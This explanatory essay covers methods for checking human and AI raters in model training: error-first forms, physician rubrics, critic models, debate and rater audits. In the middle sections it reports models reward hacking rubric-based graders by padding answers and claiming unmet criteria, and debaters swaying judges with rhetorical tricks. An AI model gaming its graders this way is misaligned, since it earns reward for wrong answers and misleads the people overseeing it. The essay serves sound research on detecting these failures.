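A rater who picks the better answer and then explains the choice may look only for reasons that support it. An error-first form has the rater look for mistakes in each answer, find a source for any doubtful claim, and only then compare the two. The same person still judges, so the main drawback is the extra time.

To build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for AI raters that judge answers about images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour. The experts were asked first to say whether each of two answers had "major errors, omissions, or inaccuracies" and briefly explain why, and then to choose the better answer. The question included omissions because a very general answer can avoid mistakes by leaving almost everything out. It specified major errors because some raters in the pilots had flagged points that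 nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

After the researchers refined the instructions, all three raters agreed about an answer's correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. The researchers had no answer key for these judgements, so the increase doesn't establish that the raters became more accurate. If each rater is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, all three agree q³ + (1 − q)³ of the time, and the increase would mean that each rater's accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%. But agreement would also rise if raters just stopped reporting debatable problems.

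Asking raters to look for errors doesn't ensure that they find them. The crowd raters studied by Hosking and colleagues had a list of errors to look for, and still marked the fewest in assertive answers. Ticking "no major errors" also takes no more work than skipping the question. Asking for a source makes it harder to approve an answer without checking it. For example, to approve a dose of gabapentin for a patient with failing kidneys, a rater would have to copy the line that gives that dose from a prescribing guide. Requiring sources would catch many invented facts, but the dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues sometimes accepted passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

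Developers can also give raters a reason to be thorough by using their written feedback to revise the model's output. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system in which people criticise a model's description of a video, and a model then uses the criticism to write the final description. The criticism has to be accurate, mention every error and explain how to fix each one. If the rater misses an error, it can remain in the final description, where someone else can find it.

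### Scoring against a rubric

Experts can also do their part before they see an answer that might persuade them. They write a rubric for each question, and an AI rater decides which criteria an answer meets. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. It gives points for desirable content and subtracts points for undesirable content. The score is

(points for all criteria met, including negative points) / (total positive points available).

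An invented rubric for the kidney patient with nerve pain shows how this works. The short answer gives the correct dose, while the long one explains that the dose must be lower than usual but then recommends one that is still too high.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that kidney disease requires a lower dose | +8 | Met | Met |
| Advises asking the kidney clinic before starting | +5 | Not met | Met |
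| Lists side effects such as drowsiness | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a dose that is too high | −10 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 11/20 = 55% | 10/20 = 50% |

The correct answer wins narrowly, but if the penalty were 5 points, the long answer would win with 75%. If the AI rater overlooked the dose, or the physician hadn't included a penalty for it, the long answer would score 100%. The rubric therefore protects against a persuasive mistake only if its author anticipates the mistake and penalizes it heavily enough, and the AI rater notices it.

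Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics as a training reward for a language model with about seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the model on HealthBench questions using several kinds of reward, then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An AI rater's overall grade | 23.9% |
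| An overall grade, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about eight points, and adding both raised it by 12. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the knowledge in the reference answer rather than the checklist format. When a reference answer was available, rubrics written by the model worked about as well as those written by people.

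HealthBench is a favourable test for training with rubrics because it also scores answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both provided the rewards during training and scored the HealthBench answers afterwards, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's weaknesses would get a higher score than it deserved. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, training with rubrics did only 7% better in relative terms than training with overall grades, compared with up to 31% better on HealthBench.

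### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of exploitation. They trained a similar small model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker AI rater (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on HealthBench.

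The researchers looked at criteria that the AI rater had newly marked as met by the model in training. With the weaker rater, the share of these judgments that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger rater, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model trained with the weaker rater improved on HealthBench from 21.4% to 29.3%, then slipped to 27.7%. The one trained with the stronger rater finished at 31.6%.

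Both AI raters made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted points that an answer only hinted at, or accepted a related statement in place of the one the rubric required. In the gabapentin example, an AI rater might give credit for explaining the need for a lower dose when the answer only mentions that kidney disease can affect medication.

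A better AI rater doesn't fix a badly designed rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger rater to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

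The rubrics made this outcome likely. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or other undesirable content. After training, the model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. Meeting more of the criteria for including content was associated with a higher number of incorrect claims, but not a higher share. By contrast, a larger share of claims was inaccurate in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

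The panel's preferences may partly reflect a dislike of long answers, because conciseness fell the most, by 2.91 points. The comparison also had no human raters. The losses were smaller on HealthBench, where penalties make up over a fifth of the rubrics' weight. Factual correctness fell by 0.42 points there, and overall quality by 0.24. More penalties may therefore help, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by changing the rubrics.

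Models can also learn to persuade an AI rater. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when it had left out the required derivation or explanation. At one point in training, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the scores no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones on those questions. The researchers had suspicious answers regraded, with the grader instructed to quote the text that met each criterion. A claim to have proved something then earns no marks unless the answer contains the proof, though a false proof might still pass.

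Another proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Neither remedy can supply a medical fact that nobody involved knows.

### Model-written critiques

A critique points out possible mistakes in an answer and leaves the decision to the rater. OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it with RLHF to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that people inserted mistakes into the code and wrote feedback as if they had just found them. The same people then compared several critiques, and could easily tell whether each one had found the mistake because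 they had put it there. This avoids much of the usual problem with ratings, at least for planted mistakes.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted mistakes than OpenAI's experienced contractors did. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* says some people could surely do better, but these contractors were representative of those who worked on ChatGPT. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. People who used CriticGPT to review code outperformed people without it 60% of the time, according to AIwire (2024).

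Another widely quoted result is less clear because two sources describe it differently. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT. Either way, the figure measures raters' preferences, and raters can prefer a critique that is convincing but wrong. CriticGPT sometimes invented errors that could mislead a reviewer. Contractors working with model critics found about as many errors as the models alone and invented fewer, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

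Later work suggests that evidence is a safer way to help raters than a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd raters to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average crowd rater and 80.6% for the crowd's majority vote.

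People were still better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the majority verdict for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The gain might be a little smaller on new sentences, because the researchers picked the confidence cutoff that worked best on the sentences they tested.

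Raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. With only search results and quotations, they did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A company would therefore need to keep testing such a tool after introducing it.

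A critique can't help with an error that the critic misses. Suppose a rater misses 60% of errors and a critic misses 30%. If they miss errors independently, and the rater accepts every correct criticism, 18% of errors get past both. If the rater also misses every error that the critic misses, 30% get past both. The rater and critic are likely to share some weaknesses, since AI raters in Jha's tests sided with the crowd more often than with experts.

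*Tampered ML* (2026) found one such weakness when AI models compared two research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models often failed to identify the flawed proposal. They favored specific detail, clearly described procedures and conventional methods, even when those features contained the flaw. The critic could therefore favor a detailed wrong answer that also persuades the rater.

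### Debate

In a debate, two models defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. A false claim should be harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supported this idea, because judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can still influence a judge when an opponent is present. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often blamed. The debaters couldn't invent facts. The 369 judges, recruited on Prolific, each read one debate but not the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking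 the right side.

In most of the debates, one side used a trick: building its case around facts from its opening speech, making its arguments longer than necessary, using professional-sounding jargon, or relying on a logical fallacy. The researchers gave each trick to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others. On average, a trick moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). So if only a wrong suspect's accuser used a trick, a judge who was otherwise evenly divided would choose that suspect about 59% of the time. The sample was too small to establish an effect for any single trick.

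The researchers kept only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and had not pushed any of them the other way, so the 8.6-point estimate is for tricks that had already worked on a model. But training on judges' verdicts would also favour tricks that work, so this selection is somewhat realistic. The experiment didn't test debates in which both sides use tricks, where the effects might partly cancel out.

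Even without the tricks, the judges were right in about 51% of debates, based on the reported counts, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because the wrong suspect was deliberately convincing. No group judged the cases without a debate, so the results can't show whether debating helped or hurt.

Even the 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience judging or taking part in debates didn't improve accuracy, and neither did familiarity with detective stories. Knowing about the particular trick didn't help judges resist it. The judges were crowd raters describing their own experience, not experts whose skill the researchers had tested, so we can infer little from this about how a kidney specialist would judge a debate about gabapentin.

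Judges who noticed which side was using a trick chose that side less often than other judges did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate overall. They may simply have distrusted that side, which was right half the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the correct side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to how hard the stories were.

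Judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. This suggests that pointing judges to evidence they can check might help, but the idea needs testing because much of the difference came from a single story about a stolen necklace. A debate about a medical answer, for example, could require both sides to link their claims to passages that the judge can open and read. A wrong answer would still win if its evidence looked better and the judge didn't understand the rebuttal.

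### Automatic checks

When a program can test an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers don't need to ask raters for their impressions. People still have to write the answer key or the tests, but confident wording can't change the result. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding true correctness also limited the rise in false approvals.

A persuasive wrong answer can still pass a check that covers too little, and a model can reach the right result with faulty reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues collected answers to mathematics and college-exam questions that had correct final results, and had three experts read each one. The experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. The sample left out questions that the model got right every time, so the rate among all correct answers was probably lower. But rewarding only the final result would have meant rewarding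 all of these flawed explanations, and a student could learn the wrong method from them.

Many questions have answers that no program can fully check, such as whether a legal strategy suits a client, whether a summary emphasises the right points, whether a research design is sound, or whether a patient's symptoms can wait until Monday. A forecast can be checked eventually, but perhaps not for ten years.

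An AI rater that compares an answer with its source can't fully replace a human rater. Gehrmann asked several language models whether news articles supported their summaries, and the models matched human judgements only 70% to 74% of the time. A model trained for this task did better. Two of the most capable models agreed with each other 89% of the time, so agreement between AI raters isn't good evidence that they are right.

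Developers can check parts of an answer automatically. A program can confirm that a web link works, that a quotation appears in its source, and that a dose falls within the range in a drug database. Anthropic's raters in 2022 often preferred answers with broken links, and a simple program would have caught those links. Automatic checks would also give raters more time for questions that need judgement. But raters might trust an answer too much because it had passed these easy checks, so the rating form should state what the program didn't test.

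### Testing whether a method works

These methods are most useful when raters can't reliably judge answers on their own, which also makes it difficult to tell whether the methods work. Sandwiching addresses this by testing the methods on a subject in which a model knows more than the raters but less than the best experts. Researchers give the raters an aid, such as critiques, and compare the raters' verdicts with those of experts who have plenty of time and all the evidence.

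A good test compares at least four sets of verdicts, from unaided raters, aided raters, the model alone and the experts. If the unaided raters match the experts 60% of the time and the aided raters 80%, the aid has closed half the gap to perfect agreement. But if the model alone matches the experts 85% of the time, the aided raters are doing worse than the model would without them.

Overall accuracy can hide an increase in false approvals. Suppose raters judge 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones:

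| | Unaided raters | Aided raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong answers approved | 40 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 75% |

The aid makes the raters more accurate but also easier to mislead. Training on their approval would then give the model slightly more reward for its mistakes.

The experiment by Jain and colleagues comes close to this design. It included crowd raters with and without assistance, an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than they were, and reference labels from higher-quality raters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes another helpful comparison. In one of its studies, both groups could search the web to check GPT-4's answers, but only one also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the guidance, not from being able to search.

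Sandwiching depends on the experts being right, so it can't directly test an aid for questions that no expert can answer. Researchers should also test aids on answers from models trained to win the aided raters' approval, because a critique tool may catch ordinary mistakes but miss those that remain after a model is trained against it.

### A small audit of a rating programme

A company can run a cheaper test on the raters it already employs to find out how often they approve answers with known mistakes, and whether persuasive writing makes them do so more often.

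Auditors could start with 100 questions and write four answers to each, two correct and two containing the same serious error, such as a wrong dose. One answer in each pair would be worded plainly and the other confidently. Experts with enough time and the relevant sources would confirm that the error matters and that the confident wording hasn't changed any facts. They need to check the wording because changing "may cause" to "causes" can make a true claim false.

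Two raters judge each answer as part of their normal work, and no rater sees more than one answer to the same question. That makes 800 judgements, or 200 of each kind. At ten minutes per judgement, the audit takes about 133 hours of rating, which would cost roughly $13,000 for experts paid $100 an hour. The results might look like this:

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 85% | 90% |
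| Wrong answers approved | 30% | 45% |

In this invented example, confident wording raises the false approval rate by 15 percentage points. The margin of error is about 9 points if the judgements are independent, but somewhat larger in practice because each rater judges many answers. The test needs the correct answers as a control, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

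In a second part of the audit, which tests preferences, raters compare two correct answers that contain the same facts and differ only in confidence or length. The longer answer can repeat points without adding any. Raters can call a tie, and the auditors swap the order of the answers for half the raters. If raters don't care about the difference, each version should win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties.

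The following results would be warnings:

- **Confident wording raises the false approval rate by 10 points or more.** Raters are then rewarding the tone of mistakes they should reject.
- **The confident or longer version wins more than 57% of 200 comparisons.** Chance would rarely produce this if raters had no preference. Even a modest preference matters, because training with a weak penalty can amplify it.
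- **Experts approve as many planted errors as crowd raters given the same time.** The company is then paying for credentials that don't improve accuracy on these questions.
- **Raters are as sure about the wrong answers they approve as about the correct ones.** The company then can't use their confidence to decide which answers need a second check. A proper scoring rule would make these reports more trustworthy.
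- **The reward model scores confident wrong answers above plain correct ones.** Training would then encourage the mistakes, even if most of the raters caught them.

The company can also test whether it would notice a problem during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI rater known biases, then trained models on its ratings. Because they knew the biases, they could tell when a model started to exploit them, and test whether an automatic system could detect this from the training logs. A company could do the same with a bias towards confident answers before relying on its own monitoring.

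Raters may do better in the audit than in their ordinary work because a single planted error is easier to find than several connected ones. *Tampered ML* treats its own results as optimistic for this reason. The auditors may also not think of every cue that a model discovers in training. They should therefore repeat the audit after each major round of training and add the new model's own mistakes on questions with known answers.
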